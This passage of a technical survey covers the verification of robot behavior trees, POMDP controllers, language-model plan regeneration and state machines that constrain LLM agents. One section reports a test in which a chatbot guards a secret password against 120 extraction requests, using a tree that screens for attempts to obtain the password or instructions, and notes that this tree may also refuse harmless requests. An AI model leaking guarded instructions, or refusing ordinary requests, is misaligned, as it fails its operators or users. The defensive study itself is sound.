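Most of these models move a robot in steps, and a real robot can hit something between steps. Serbinowska and colleagues modelled a simplified version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Their model checks the distance between two aircraft every six seconds. At 700 feet per second, one of the speeds in their tests, an aircraft flies 4,200 feet in that time, so two aircraft could collide between checks without the model recording it. The researchers therefore say their proof can't support any claim about the safety of the real system.

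Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, work out how fine the steps have to be. They wrote a model of five robots that cross a map of 50 × 50 squares, and a ROS 2 program with the same logic. The model has to meet three conditions:

- The width of a square is less than the length of the robot divided by √2. A robot's positions before and after a diagonal step then overlap, so the model can't miss a collision between them. For robots 0.4 metres long, the limit is 0.283 metres, and the squares are 0.255 metres wide.
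- Crossing a square takes more than twice the time between two laser scans. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, the robots must stay below 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second.
- The distance at which a robot stops for an obstacle is greater than the width of a square. Here it is 0.3 metres.

The researchers also used simulations to correct the model. If two robots collided in a simulation but the model checker had found no collision, they took this as evidence that the model was too coarse, and they made its steps finer.

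A configuration can meet the conditions and still be unsafe. In one test, all five robots drove at 0.5 metres per second, well below the limit, and waited equally long when something blocked their way. The model checker still found a collision. Trinh and colleagues explain that the robots kept reaching crossings at the same time because they moved in step.

### How much a successful test shows

Trinh and colleagues ran the ROS 2 program five times for each of six configurations and compared the results with the model checker's.

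| Configuration | Model checker | Simulations without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three configurations with mixed speeds | No collision possible | 15 of 15 |
| Same speed and waiting time for all robots | Collision possible | 3 of 5 |
| Same speed for all robots, slower scans | Collision possible | 2 of 5 |
| Mixed speeds, slower scans, one robot above the speed limit | Collision possible | 0 of 5 |

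A developer who ran the second configuration only once would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the robots run at the same time and small differences in timing determine whether two of them meet.

Even five successful runs are weak evidence. A system that fails in 45 percent of its runs will still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. These figures assume that the runs are independent and take place under conditions like those in which the robot will work.

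Most of the evidence for the mixed-speed configurations therefore comes from the model checker, which explored about 16,000 to 21,000 states for each. The simulations help show that the model matches the program, but they can't show how physical robots would behave, because the program generated its own laser scans and the robots had no wheels that could slip.

Field tests can reveal problems that nobody included in a model. For example, the students around the Nav2 robots on campus did not follow any rules that a researcher had written. But field tests take time, and it is hard to repeat the exact timing that led to a failure. Developers can try to reproduce a model checker's counterexample in a simulator.

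According to Trinh and colleagues, developers don't use formal methods more because they see them as a complicated extra step with little benefit, and because they lack suitable tools and clear guidance. It is also hard to turn a formal model into a program that does the same thing. Trinh and colleagues wrote their model and program by hand and compared them on selected cases, so they had no proof that the two always agree. They want to generate both from a common source in future.

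### Monitors that watch the run

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a property while the robot is working. It examines only the current run, so it doesn't have to explore millions of states, and it can detect when an assumption behind a proof no longer holds. Ingrand uses the same formal translation of a tree both to verify the tree in advance and to check it as it runs.

In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) proved that a drone navigates correctly through a simulated neighborhood if it moves at most one square at a time. This was too slow, but when they let the drone fly faster, it could hit obstacles or keep overshooting its goal and turning round forever, so they needed monitors.

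They added two monitors to the tree. One detects when the next move would end in an obstacle, and the other detects when the drone is about to reverse direction. The drone normally moves two squares at a time, but only one if either monitor detects a problem.

The user writes each property in temporal logic, and a program turns it into a state machine that can have several possible next states. The monitor keeps track of all the states this machine could be in:

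- If no possible state is left, the run has violated the property.
- If the machine can reach a state in which nothing can violate the property any more, the property is true.
- Otherwise the result is still open.

For the rule "never fly south immediately after flying north", the monitor has to record that the drone has just flown north. If the next direction is south, no possible state is left. The monitor reports the violation and can then start again.

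A monitor like this can't detect that a drone will never reach its goal, because the drone might still arrive however long it has been flying. Serbinowska and colleagues therefore monitor reversals, which are easy to detect and cause the particular loop they wanted to prevent. A drone that circles a block of obstacles would not trigger this monitor.

A monitor with finite memory can be part of the model that a checker explores. Serbinowska and colleagues proved that the tree with both monitors avoids obstacles. The model checker found a crash when the first monitor was removed and an endless loop when the second was removed. Proving that the drone always reaches its goals took about 25 minutes on a 9 × 9 grid, so they did not complete this check for any other grid.

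Monitors have to report violations in time. The researchers also tried Copilot, a NASA tool that generates monitors. Its collision monitor worked as intended, but its reversal monitor reported each violation one step late, after the drone had already turned back. The tool's documentation explains this delay.

Some monitors work outside the tree and can block a leaf's commands. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, place one between the program that requests a long-running task, such as navigation, and the server that carries it out. ROS 2 calls such a task an action and uses five channels for it, so the monitor matches messages across the channels by the task's ID. Its response to a violation depends on how far the task has progressed.

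| Message that violates the rule | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| A request for a new task | Rejects the task without passing it to the server |
| The server's acceptance of a task | Cancels the task and reports it to the client as rejected |
| A progress or status report | Tries to cancel the task and withholds the report |

Blocking messages would not be enough. If the monitor dropped a request, the client would wait for an answer that never comes. If it only withheld a progress report, the robot would keep moving.

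Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. The monitor allowed the robot to drive only when the arm was in a safe position, and it rejected any new request to move the arm or open the gripper while the robot was driving. They did not have to change Nav2 or the arm's control software. The same rule would apply to requests from a badly written leaf, as long as they pass through the monitor.

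The tree still needs a branch for rejected requests. If the monitor rejects "Go to cup" because the arm is extended, the leaf will probably return failure. A tree with no action for folding the arm would then fail or repeat the request forever. The model of the tree should therefore include rejection as a possible result.

*BT-Agent* (2026) similarly checks a physical skill's arguments and preconditions before the skill can start, such as whether the robot has a location for the place it should drive to. How the robot responds physically also depends on its sensors and on how its controllers stop. Cancelling a navigation task doesn't immediately stop a heavy robot.

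Monitoring also takes time. In the version that Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested, the monitor sends each event to a separate program and waits for its verdict. The total delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. All the channels of one monitor share one connection, so tasks running at the same time could delay one another. The tests did not measure this because they ran tasks one after another.

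A team that can't accept such delays can use the monitor only to record events and check the log afterwards. This lets the team check every field test against the properties it proved about the model, but it doesn't prevent accidents. If a log violates one of those properties, either the model or the software that runs the tree is wrong, even if the robot appeared to do its job.

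## When a task needs more than a fixed plan

All of these checks rely on the plan having finite memory. That limit can make a robot perform worse when it cannot observe everything that matters and has to act on what it saw or heard earlier. In small problems, one can calculate exactly how much worse.

### Finite-state controllers and their value

The standard model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finite sets of states, actions and observations, and five further parts:

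- *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*
- *Z*(*o* | *a*, *s′*), the probability that the robot then observes *o*
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for action *a* in state *s*
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ*ᵗ*
- *b₀*(*s*), the probability that the task starts in state *s*.

A finite-state controller is a state machine that serves as the plan for such a task, with its states as its only memory. Grześ, Poupart and Hoey, in *Isomorph-free Branch and Bound Search for Finite State Controllers*, describe it with two functions. φ(*n*) is the action in memory state *n*, and ψ(*n*, *o*) is the next memory state after observation *o*. The controller's value *V*(*n*, *s*) is the total discounted reward it can expect from memory state *n* when the world is in state *s*:

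*V*(*n*, *s*) = *R*(*s*, φ(*n*)) + γ Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, φ(*n*)) *Z*(*o* | φ(*n*), *s′*) *V*(ψ(*n*, *o*), *s′*)

The sum covers every next state *s′* and observation *o*. Each pair of a memory state and a world state has one such equation. The equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly. If the controller starts in *n₁*, its overall value is Σ *b₀*(*s*) *V*(*n₁*, *s*).

### The tiger problem

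*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains such controllers with a robot facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The robot can also listen, which loses 1 point and gives the tiger's correct side 85 percent of the time. After the robot opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again. The discount factor here is 0.95. *POMDP Example Domains*, a collection of test problems, lists a version with this value alongside the original value of 0.75.

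A controller with one memory state has to repeat the same action forever. If it always listens, its value satisfies *V* = −1 + 0.95*V*, so *V* = −20. Always opening the same door gives an average reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 per step, or a discounted total of −900.

A second state doesn't help. A controller with one state for listening and one for opening a door can base its decision only on the latest report. Opening a door on a single report earns at best 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, which is worse than paying 1 to listen again. The same applies to a controller with one listening state and a state for each door. The value equations give these results:

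| Memory states | Plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen forever | −20 |
| 3 | Listen once, then open the other door | −73.6 |
| 3 | Open the right-hand door after two reports in a row of a tiger on the left | −37.8 |
| 4 | Open the right-hand door after three such reports in a row | −16.4 |
| 5 | Listen until one side has two more reports than the other, then open the other door | 19.4 |

The last plan needs three listening states, for a lead of one report on the left, no lead, and a lead of one on the right. The other two states open the doors. Let *V₀* be its value with no lead, *V₊* its value when the correct side leads by one, and *V₋* its value when the wrong side leads by one. Then

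*V₀* = −1 + 0.95 (0.85 *V₊* + 0.15 *V₋*)

*V₊* = −1 + 0.95 (0.85 (10 + 0.95 *V₀*) + 0.15 *V₀*)

*V₋* = −1 + 0.95 (0.15 (−100 + 0.95 *V₀*) + 0.85 *V₀*)

and the solution is *V₀* ≈ 19.37. With a lead of two reports, the robot picks the correct door 97 percent of the time.

Grześ and colleagues list a value of 19.3 for the best five-state controller in this problem. They give the same figure as the upper limit for controllers of any size, so adding more states cannot improve the result. The best one-state controller scores about 39 points lower.

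The number of states a controller needs depends on details such as how accurately the robot hears. If reports are correct only 65 percent of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the robot should wait until one door has five more reports than the other. That takes 11 states, nine for listening and two for opening the doors. They add that no known formula gives an upper limit on the size of the best controller based on the size of the problem.

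A behavior tree can follow the same plan by storing the lead in a blackboard entry, since a tree with a variable that takes finitely many values can express whatever a finite-state machine can.

### How hard it is to find the best controller

With three actions and two observations, there are 3⁵ × 5¹⁰, or about 2.4 billion, ways to fill in a five-state controller. Many of them are the same plan with the states in a different order. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) proposed a search that builds controllers piece by piece and abandons a partial one when even an optimistic estimate of its value falls below the best result so far. Grześ and colleagues improved the estimates and skipped equivalent controllers. For the tiger problem, this reduced the number of full and partial controllers to evaluate from 911,940 to 4,418, and the search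 took 1.4 seconds.

Faster methods improve a controller in small steps and can get stuck at a local optimum. Three of them averaged −20.2, −6.3 and 6.9 on the tiger problem with five-state controllers, so the first did no better than listening forever. All three search among controllers that may act at random, which should be an advantage.

Finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Kumar and Zilberstein note in *History-Based Controller Design and Optimization for Partially Observable MDPs* that this is true even of reactive controllers with one state per observation. The problem is also NP-hard if the controller may act at random, and Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that placing this version in NP would settle long-standing open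 questions.

Without a limit on memory, finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. With discounted rewards over an unlimited time, the problem is undecidable, according to the overview in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026).

More memory can also make the search easier. Bovy and colleagues study plans that have to work well in the worst of *n* possible environments. When the robot gets no useful observations and its plan may depend on the time step, finding the best controller is NP-complete if the controller has at least *n* memory states. The controller can then pick one of *n* action sequences at random and store its choice. If the memory limit may be lower than *n* by some fixed percentage, the problem is as hard as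 deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than NP. With informative observations, the problem is that hard even with *n* states.

For some problems, no finite controller is optimal. Kaelbling and colleagues mention problems with only two world states in which the best plan has to count without limit. Because later rewards are discounted, a finite plan can still come arbitrarily close to the optimum, but it may be enormous. In the tiger problem, everything after step 240 changes the discounted total by less than 0.01. A plan that listed a separate action for every possible series of reports up to that step would have about 2²⁴⁰ branches.

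Small controllers are often good enough in practice. Grześ and colleagues tested theirs on LaCasa, a phone application that estimates the risk to a person with dementia and decides on actions such as prompting the person or calling a caregiver. The existing version did its calculations on a remote server, which drained the battery and required a data connection. A phone can run a small controller itself by looking up one table entry per step. For a model with 16 world states, a controller with six memory states scored 294.0, against an upper limit of 294.3 for any controller. For a model with 640 world states, a controller with three memory states scored 292.0, against an upper limit of 294.9.

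### Small plans that solve many problems

A plan with few states can also work for an unlimited number of different problems. Bonet, Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Automatic Derivation of Memoryless Policies and Finite-State Controllers Using Classical Planners*, begin with a corridor of five cells. The robot starts near the left end, marked A, and has to visit the right end, marked B, and come back. It can see a mark only when it is standing on it. Two memory states are enough:

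- In the first, the robot moves right until it sees B, then switches to the second.
- In the second, it moves left until it sees A.

This controller works in a corridor of any length, because every step to the right brings the robot one cell closer to B. It also works if a move sometimes fails.

Bonet and colleagues derive such controllers automatically. They fix the number of memory states and turn every possible rule of the form "in memory state *q*, after observation *o*, do *a* and switch to *q′*" into an action for an ordinary planner. The planner searches for a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting situation and never uses two different rules for the same *q* and *o*. The rules in that sequence form the controller.

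| Task | Problem given to the planner | Memory states | Planning time | Controller also works for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one end of a corridor and return | 4 cells | 2 | Under 0.1 s | Any length |
| Visit the corners of four halls in a square | 4 × 4 cells | 4 | 5,731 s | Any size |
| Collect a green block from a tower | 6 blocks | 2 | 0.8 s | Any number of blocks |
| Carry balls to another room | 3 grippers, up to 5 balls | 2 | 4,996 s | Any number of grippers and balls |
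| Search a grid for a prize | 4 × 4 cells | 1 | Under 0.1 s | Any height, but not any width |

The ball carrier doesn't need to keep a count in memory, because its sensors show whether any balls are left, whether a gripper is free and whether it is holding a ball. It fills its grippers, changes rooms, empties the grippers and repeats this until no balls remain.

The last row of the table shows that a controller may generalize in only one direction. Bonet and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from the original problem whether a controller will work for others. The planner guarantees only that the controller solves the original problem. Model checking corridors of 5, 10 and 20 cells would prove nothing about a corridor of 21, so the general claim needs a separate argument, such as the one about getting closer to B.

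Their controllers also must reach the goal but need not stop there, which matters if the robot can't observe that it has finished. *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning* (2019) adds an explicit final state. It requires the controller to solve every problem in a set whose problems share the same facts and actions but have different starting situations and goals. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) compares an ordinary plan to the output of a function for one input, and a general plan to the function itself.

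### What a fixed plan cannot absorb

A general plan still covers only variations of one kind of task. Four kinds of change are beyond it:

- **Unforeseen objects.** Someone leaves a shopping bag in front of the cup, and no condition in the plan tests for bags and no branch moves them.
- **Unlimited counting.** The robot has to fetch one cup for each guest who has passed it, and can't see the guests again.
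- **New goals.** The user now wants the cup washed first.
- **New rules.** The gripper has worn out and needs two attempts to close.

The second limit has a short proof. Suppose a controller has 100 memory states. There are 101 possible numbers of guests from 0 to 100, so the controller must end up in the same state for at least two of them. It then does the same thing in both cases and brings the wrong number of cups in at least one. Limiting the number of guests would solve the problem, but no finite controller can do the task without such a limit.

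### Changing the plan during the run

The smallest change to a fixed plan is to add a planner that expands the tree whenever a condition fails, like the one that had a robot put down its cube to clear the path. If such a planner has a fixed list of facts and actions and never expands the same set of facts twice, it can add only finitely many branches. It can handle the shopping bag only if its list already includes an action that moves bags.

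A language model can propose a repair that isn't on any list of preconditions and effects. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* describes how LLM-BT finds the failed node and attaches a corrective subtree. BETR-XP-LLM, by Styrud and colleagues, also gives the model the error messages. Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* that BETR-XP-LLM combines a planner for long tasks with a language model that handles unexpected failures and explains its reasoning to the operator. They consider LLM-BT less general because it interprets keywords with rigid if-then rules.

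For the cup robot, a repair might place "Move bag aside" before "Grasp cup". This works only if the robot has a skill for moving bags. The old tree's safety proof also doesn't cover this new action, which could break fragile items in the bag, such as eggs.

Fabric, the system that has a language model write state machines, can replace the whole plan. When an event occurs that the plan doesn't handle, Fabric can fall back to requesting a new one. It can load the new plan while the old one is still running, and it validates each plan against the robot's capabilities. Its developers argue that regenerating plans lets a robot behave deterministically even in an unpredictable environment. The behavior is deterministic within each plan, but which plan comes next depends on the language model.

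### A state machine that gains states

A designer can also prepare the changes in advance. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a puzzle in which a language-model agent has to find out which objects make a machine light up. At first, the machine lights up only when two particular objects are on it together. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without notice, and a different object is enough on its own.

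One version of the agent followed a state machine with four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. In another version, a second, smaller model checked for signs that the rule had changed. If it found them, the program added a state for investigating the change, with transitions to and from the existing states. A third version had no state machine.

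| Agent | Correct answers in 110 runs | Answered before seeing any effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| No state machine | 96 | 12 |
| Fixed state machine | 85 | 24 |
| State machine that can gain states | 98 | 10 |

The added states improved results over the fixed state machine, mostly because fewer agents answered too early, but the gain over having no state machine was only two runs. The fixed machine was more useful when the second rule was harder. Among runs in which the agent had seen evidence of the change, the fixed machine accounted for 94 percent of the improvement in accuracy. The method brought no reliable gain when the order of the objects mattered or when the device in the task lit up only 70 percent of the time.

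This machine stays bounded because the designers wrote four possible additions and each can occur at most once, so it never has more than eight states. A reviewer can check all 16 combinations of additions before the run. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed machine could contain all these states from the start, but they prefer to keep the machine small until there is evidence that it needs more. The count of eight excludes the agent's growing conversation, which is also memory.

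### How a run loses its bound

Regeneration has no such list of additions. Suppose the first plan has *n₁* states, the second *n₂*, and so on. After *k* plans, the run may have used

*n₁* + *n₂* + … + *nₖ*

plan states. Every term is finite, but if there is no limit on *k*, no number fixed in advance covers every run.

Limiting the size of each plan does not restore the bound. A fixed list of skills and a maximum size allow only finitely many plans, but the language model can choose among them using a record of the run that keeps growing. For the robot with the guests, the model could read the number of arrivals from a log and issue the plan "fetch one cup" that many times, whether 7 or 300. Together, these small plans can match any number of arrivals, which no finite controller can do.

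That is the benefit of regeneration, and it is also why a check before the run can't cover everything. A generator with an unlimited record can store a Turing machine's tape, as can a tree with unlimited integers, so no program can decide in every case whether the run will reach a dangerous state.

To restore the bound, a validator can reject plans with more than *n* states and the executor can allow at most *r* replacements. The run then uses at most (*r* + 1)*n* plan states, or 300 if *n* is 50 and *r* is five. The blackboard and whatever the generator carries over from one plan to the next must also be bounded. After the last replacement, the robot needs a fixed final plan, such as returning to its charger and calling a person.

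A safety property can hold for the whole run even without a limit on replacements. For the cup robot, the property could be that it always has enough charge to get back to its charger. Three things have to be true:

1. The property holds when the first plan starts.
2. Each plan keeps it true until the next one takes over, from any situation in which the plan might start.
3. It stays true while the robot waits for a new plan and during the switch.

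Each plan then ends in a safe situation from which the next can start. The third condition is easy to overlook. A language model can take a minute or two to write a new tree, and a drone would have to hover or land during that time.

Liveness properties don't carry over in this way. Even if every plan satisfies "eventually, the robot delivers the cup or requests a new plan", the robot may keep requesting new plans and never deliver the cup. Limiting the number of replacements ends this loop but doesn't guarantee delivery.

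### What to check again after each change

A small change to a tree can invalidate a proof about a distant branch, because the new tree can reach situations that the old one never did.

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new leaf | The skill exists, its parameters are valid, and the model describes its effects |
| A new blackboard entry or loop | Its range or number of repetitions has a limit |
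| A new branch | It comes after the safety guards, and no memory node keeps ticks from reaching them |
| A new action | It does not undo a fact that another branch relies on |
| A new object | The model of the surroundings includes it |
| A new goal | Someone has rewritten the property that says what the plan should achieve |
| A switch during the run | The proof covers every situation in which the switch can happen |

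After any of these changes, the model checker has to test all the safety properties again on the complete new plan. Checking only the new branch would miss conflicts with the old ones.

The last row includes data that the old plan leaves behind. Suppose the cup robot gets a new tree while it is charging, and the blackboard entry *charging* is still set to yes. If the new tree keeps the condition "Battery OK?" but its version of "Recharge" uses a different entry, nothing sets *charging* back to no, and the robot stays at its charger with a full battery. A check that starts with an empty blackboard would not find this fault.

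Some earlier results remain valid. A table of a neural network's outputs still applies if the network and its possible inputs haven't changed. A monitor between the plan and the robot also keeps enforcing its rules on every new plan, as long as the plan's commands pass through it and its rules cover them.

Repeating the model check need not take long, since BehaVerify can check some large trees in seconds, much less time than a language model needs to write a new tree. Updating the model of the surroundings is harder. Before the checker can verify anything about the shopping bag, someone has to describe what happens when the robot pushes it. If the language model writes that description too, the proof depends on the language model's guess about what happens to the eggs.

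## Putting language-model agents inside a tree or state machine

A language model can also work inside a plan that people have written. The model carries out the steps, such as writing a database query or answering a customer, and a state machine or behavior tree determines which step can come next. The usual alternative is a free loop, in which the model chooses each action itself after reading the results of earlier ones. ReAct, the baseline in two of the studies below, is a version of this loop in which the model writes a short thought before each action.

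### A state machine for database questions

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave language models state machines for several kinds of task. One of these machines has six states and is used to answer questions from a database whose tables the model has not seen before.

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Init | A program lists the tables | Observe |
| Observe | The model looks up the columns of a table | Solve |
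| Solve | The model writes a query and the database runs it | Verify, if the query works |
| Verify | The model judges whether the result answers the question | End, if it submits the result |
| Error | The model explores the tables to find out what went wrong | Solve, after it looks up a table; Verify, after a query that works |
| End | The run stops | None |

If the database returns an error message in any of the four middle states, the agent moves to the "Error" state. A program decides this by searching the output for certain words. When the output varies too much for that, the designer can have a language model choose the next state instead. Each state has its own short instruction for the model, and the run ends after a maximum number of transitions.

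The table compares this method with ReAct. Costs are for the whole set of tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with ReAct | Solved with StateFlow | Cost with ReAct | Cost with StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,034 database questions | GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 63.7% | $17.70 | $3.82 |
| 1,034 database questions | GPT-4 | 60.2% | 69.3% | $147 | $36 |
| 200 command-line tasks | GPT-3.5 | 32.5% | 36.0% | $3.28 | $0.63 |
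| 200 command-line tasks | GPT-4 | 31.5% | 39.0% | $20.40 | $5.02 |
| 134 household tasks in a text game | GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 83.3% | $6.60 | $2.60 |

On the database questions, the share of failed commands fell from 16.3 to 6.8 percent with GPT-3.5 and from 3.9 to 1.9 percent with GPT-4. The savings come mainly from shorter prompts. The ReAct prompt for these questions has 2,043 tokens (word pieces) and is sent to the model at every step, while the longest StateFlow instruction has about 400.

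Part of GPT-3.5's gain came from a better procedure rather than the state machine itself. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe the same order of steps, GPT-3.5 solved 57.7 percent of the questions, achieving about half of the improvement. GPT-4 solved 57.9 percent with the rewritten prompt, slightly less than with the original, so it gained only when a program enforced the order. GPT-3.5's score fell by 5.9 points when "Observe" was removed from the machine, 4.9 when "Error" was removed and 1.5 when "Verify" was removed.

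The machine has six states, but the agent as a whole has far more memory than that. Its transition function is

δ: *S* × Γ\* → *S*

where *S* is the set of states and Γ\* is the set of all possible message histories. The model reads a conversation that grows with every step, and only the limit on transitions keeps it from growing forever.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) addresses the growing conversation in an agent for engineering simulations. Its state machine follows StateFlow. At set transitions, a program rebuilds the model's context from files so that it holds only what the next step needs. The machine also has a state for asking an engineer, which it enters when the agent is uncertain or has repeatedly failed to repair a step. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs, with another agent playing the engineer, and its context stayed bounded in all of them. Its memory was not bounded in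 the same way, because the agent can still read the growing files.

### Rules or a model for choosing the next state

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical state machines and separates the choice of transition from the work done in each state. Either a fixed rule or a language model chooses the transition. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the machine may take it. If the guards leave only one transition, the program takes it without calling the model. However, a guard can itself be a call to a language model, in which case it is only as reliable as that model's answers.

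In one state machine, a language model writes tests and then program code, and an ordinary program runs the tests. If any test fails, the machine goes back and the model tries again. When the attempts run out, the user gets the version that passed the most tests. Another state machine answers questions about a scene. If the model classifies a question as a counting question, it only lists the matching objects, and a program counts them.

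Chen and colleagues compared these machines against a single prompt to the same model. The table gives the score with the prompt alone, then the score with the machine. The middle column shows how well the model names the classes in a software design.

| Model | Code that works (%) | Class names (F1 score) | Correct answers about scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.1 → 85.4 | 57.4 → 71.6 | 70.0 → 75.3 |
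| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8 → 90.7 | 69.0 → 80.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 → 88.8 | 73.4 → 76.8 | 86.0 → 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 → 90.2 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 90.7 → 88.3 |
| A specialized model for each task | 89.8 → 91.3 | 73.9 → 75.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 |

The state machines helped most with class names. Software engineers have an established procedure for this task, and models have little training data for it. GPT-4o did slightly worse with a state machine on the other two tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that large models can already handle these tasks without help. However, they developed the state machines on smaller models, so the designs may suit smaller models better.

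### Language models as leaves of a behavior tree

In a behavior tree, a language model can serve as an action leaf, which reads its prompt from the blackboard and writes its answer back, or as a condition leaf. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) presents Dendron, a Python library with both kinds of leaf. For a condition, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a few permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", and returns success or failure depending on which is most likely, so the model doesn't generate any text.

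Kelley tested the idea with a chatbot that has a password in its instructions and must not reveal it. The baseline was the model alone. The tree puts a check in front of it:

```
Fallback (root)
├── Sequence: Unsafe request
│   ├── Condition: Asking for the password or the instructions?
│   └── Action: Handle unsafe request
└── Action: Answer with the language model
```

Six small open models received 120 requests designed to extract the password. On their own, they kept it secret in 23 to 80 percent of cases. With the tree, and with each model both checking requests and answering them, they kept it secret in 96 to 100 percent. Kelley then used the best classifier among them to check requests for all six. Five models stayed above 95 percent, but one fell to 56 percent for reasons that remain unclear.

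The test counted only leaked passwords, so a tree that refused every request would have scored 100 percent. One model was barely better than chance at telling attacks from harmless requests, yet its tree stopped every attack. That tree may therefore refuse many harmless requests too.

Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, let the model choose only from short lists. Each tree node has a few named fields, such as a skill and an object, and a list of candidates for each field. The program gives a candidate the score

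*s* = (1/*m*) Σ log *P*(*tⱼ* | *x*, *p*, *t₁*, …, *tⱼ₋₁*)

and picks the candidate with the highest score. Here *t₁* to *tₘ* are the candidate's tokens, *x* describes the task and the current situation, and *p* describes the field. Dividing by *m* reduces the advantage of short labels. The computer processes *x* only once for all candidates. The complete method was 2.4 to 4.2 times faster than having the model generate its choice token by token.

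After each action, a separate program checks whether the action had its intended effect. If it did not, the tree does not move on, even if the model reports that it has finished.

In a simulated stacking task, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded in all ten runs with the tree. Without the tree, it could choose any action at any time, and it failed all ten runs, taking 60 actions out of order in total. In a harder task, a robot had to sort four groceries into bins. It succeeded in 18 of 30 runs when each node offered only its own candidates, but in none when every node offered all the candidates, because after grasping an object the model kept choosing to grasp again. Both versions used the same tree, which rejected the wrong choices, so the difference came from the shorter lists of candidates.

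A short list of candidates is a problem when none of them is right. Wake and Wagle added an "abstain" option, and the model chose it in 28 of 30 cases with no valid candidate. But in 30 cases with a valid candidate, the model picked the right one only 17 times. Changing the order of the candidates also changed many of the model's choices.

### A refund agent with five states

A state machine can limit which tools a language model can call. In a company's refund agent, for example, the model can call only the tool listed for the current state.

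| State | What the model does | Tool | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks for an email address and an order number | Order search | Check, if both match one order |
| Check | Asks what went wrong and picks a reason from a list | None | Confirm, if the order is less than 30 days old, has no earlier refund and the reason qualifies; otherwise Close |
| Confirm | Proposes an amount and judges whether the customer agrees | None | Pay, if the customer agrees; otherwise Close |
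| Pay | Submits the amount | Refund, one call only | Close |
| Close | Writes a final message | None | None |

An ordinary program checks the order data and limits the refund to the price of the order. A tool error or a tenth model call in the same state also leads to "Close", and the program then passes the case to an employee.

No transition leads back to an earlier state, so a conversation can take only four routes. It can close after "Identify", after "Check", after "Confirm" or after "Pay". This excludes several sequences of actions, whatever the model writes:

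- a refund before the search has found the order
- a refund for an order that is too old or already has one
- a refund that skips "Confirm"
- a second refund in the same conversation
- an endless series of model calls.

A model checker can prove this by letting every language-model call return any output that its state allows. The proof holds for any language model and any customer, however manipulative. It assumes that the model has no other way to reach the payment service, such as a general command line, and it covers only one conversation at a time. If a customer opens two at once, both could pass "Check" before either issues a refund, so the payment service has to reject the second refund.

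Much can still go wrong inside the permitted states.

| State | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Identify | A stranger who knows the email address and order number gets through, or the model reveals the customer's home address |
| Check | The model believes a false claim that a vase arrived broken, or turns away a customer whose vase really did |
| Confirm | The model takes "I'm not sure" as agreement, or promises a voucher that doesn't exist |
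| Pay | The model refunds three vases when only one was broken |
| Close | The model announces a refund although the payment failed |

The designer can turn some of these judgements into rules. A program can calculate the amount from the price of the broken item, and a button can replace the model's reading of "I'm not sure". Deciding whether the vase arrived broken still takes judgement.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested a related design on simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model first turned each company's policy into a graph of steps. After every customer message, a second model call found the first step not yet done and prompted the agent to do it. A program stored the position in the graph. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. The baseline is the same model with ReAct.

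| Company | Model | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT 5.4 | 46% | 62% |
| Shop | GPT 5.4 | 60% | 61% |
| Telephone company | GPT 5.4 | 19% | 61% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 68% |

The telephone company gained the most. Its policy contains long sequences of diagnosis and repair, and 54 percent of its requirements concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5 percent for the other two companies.

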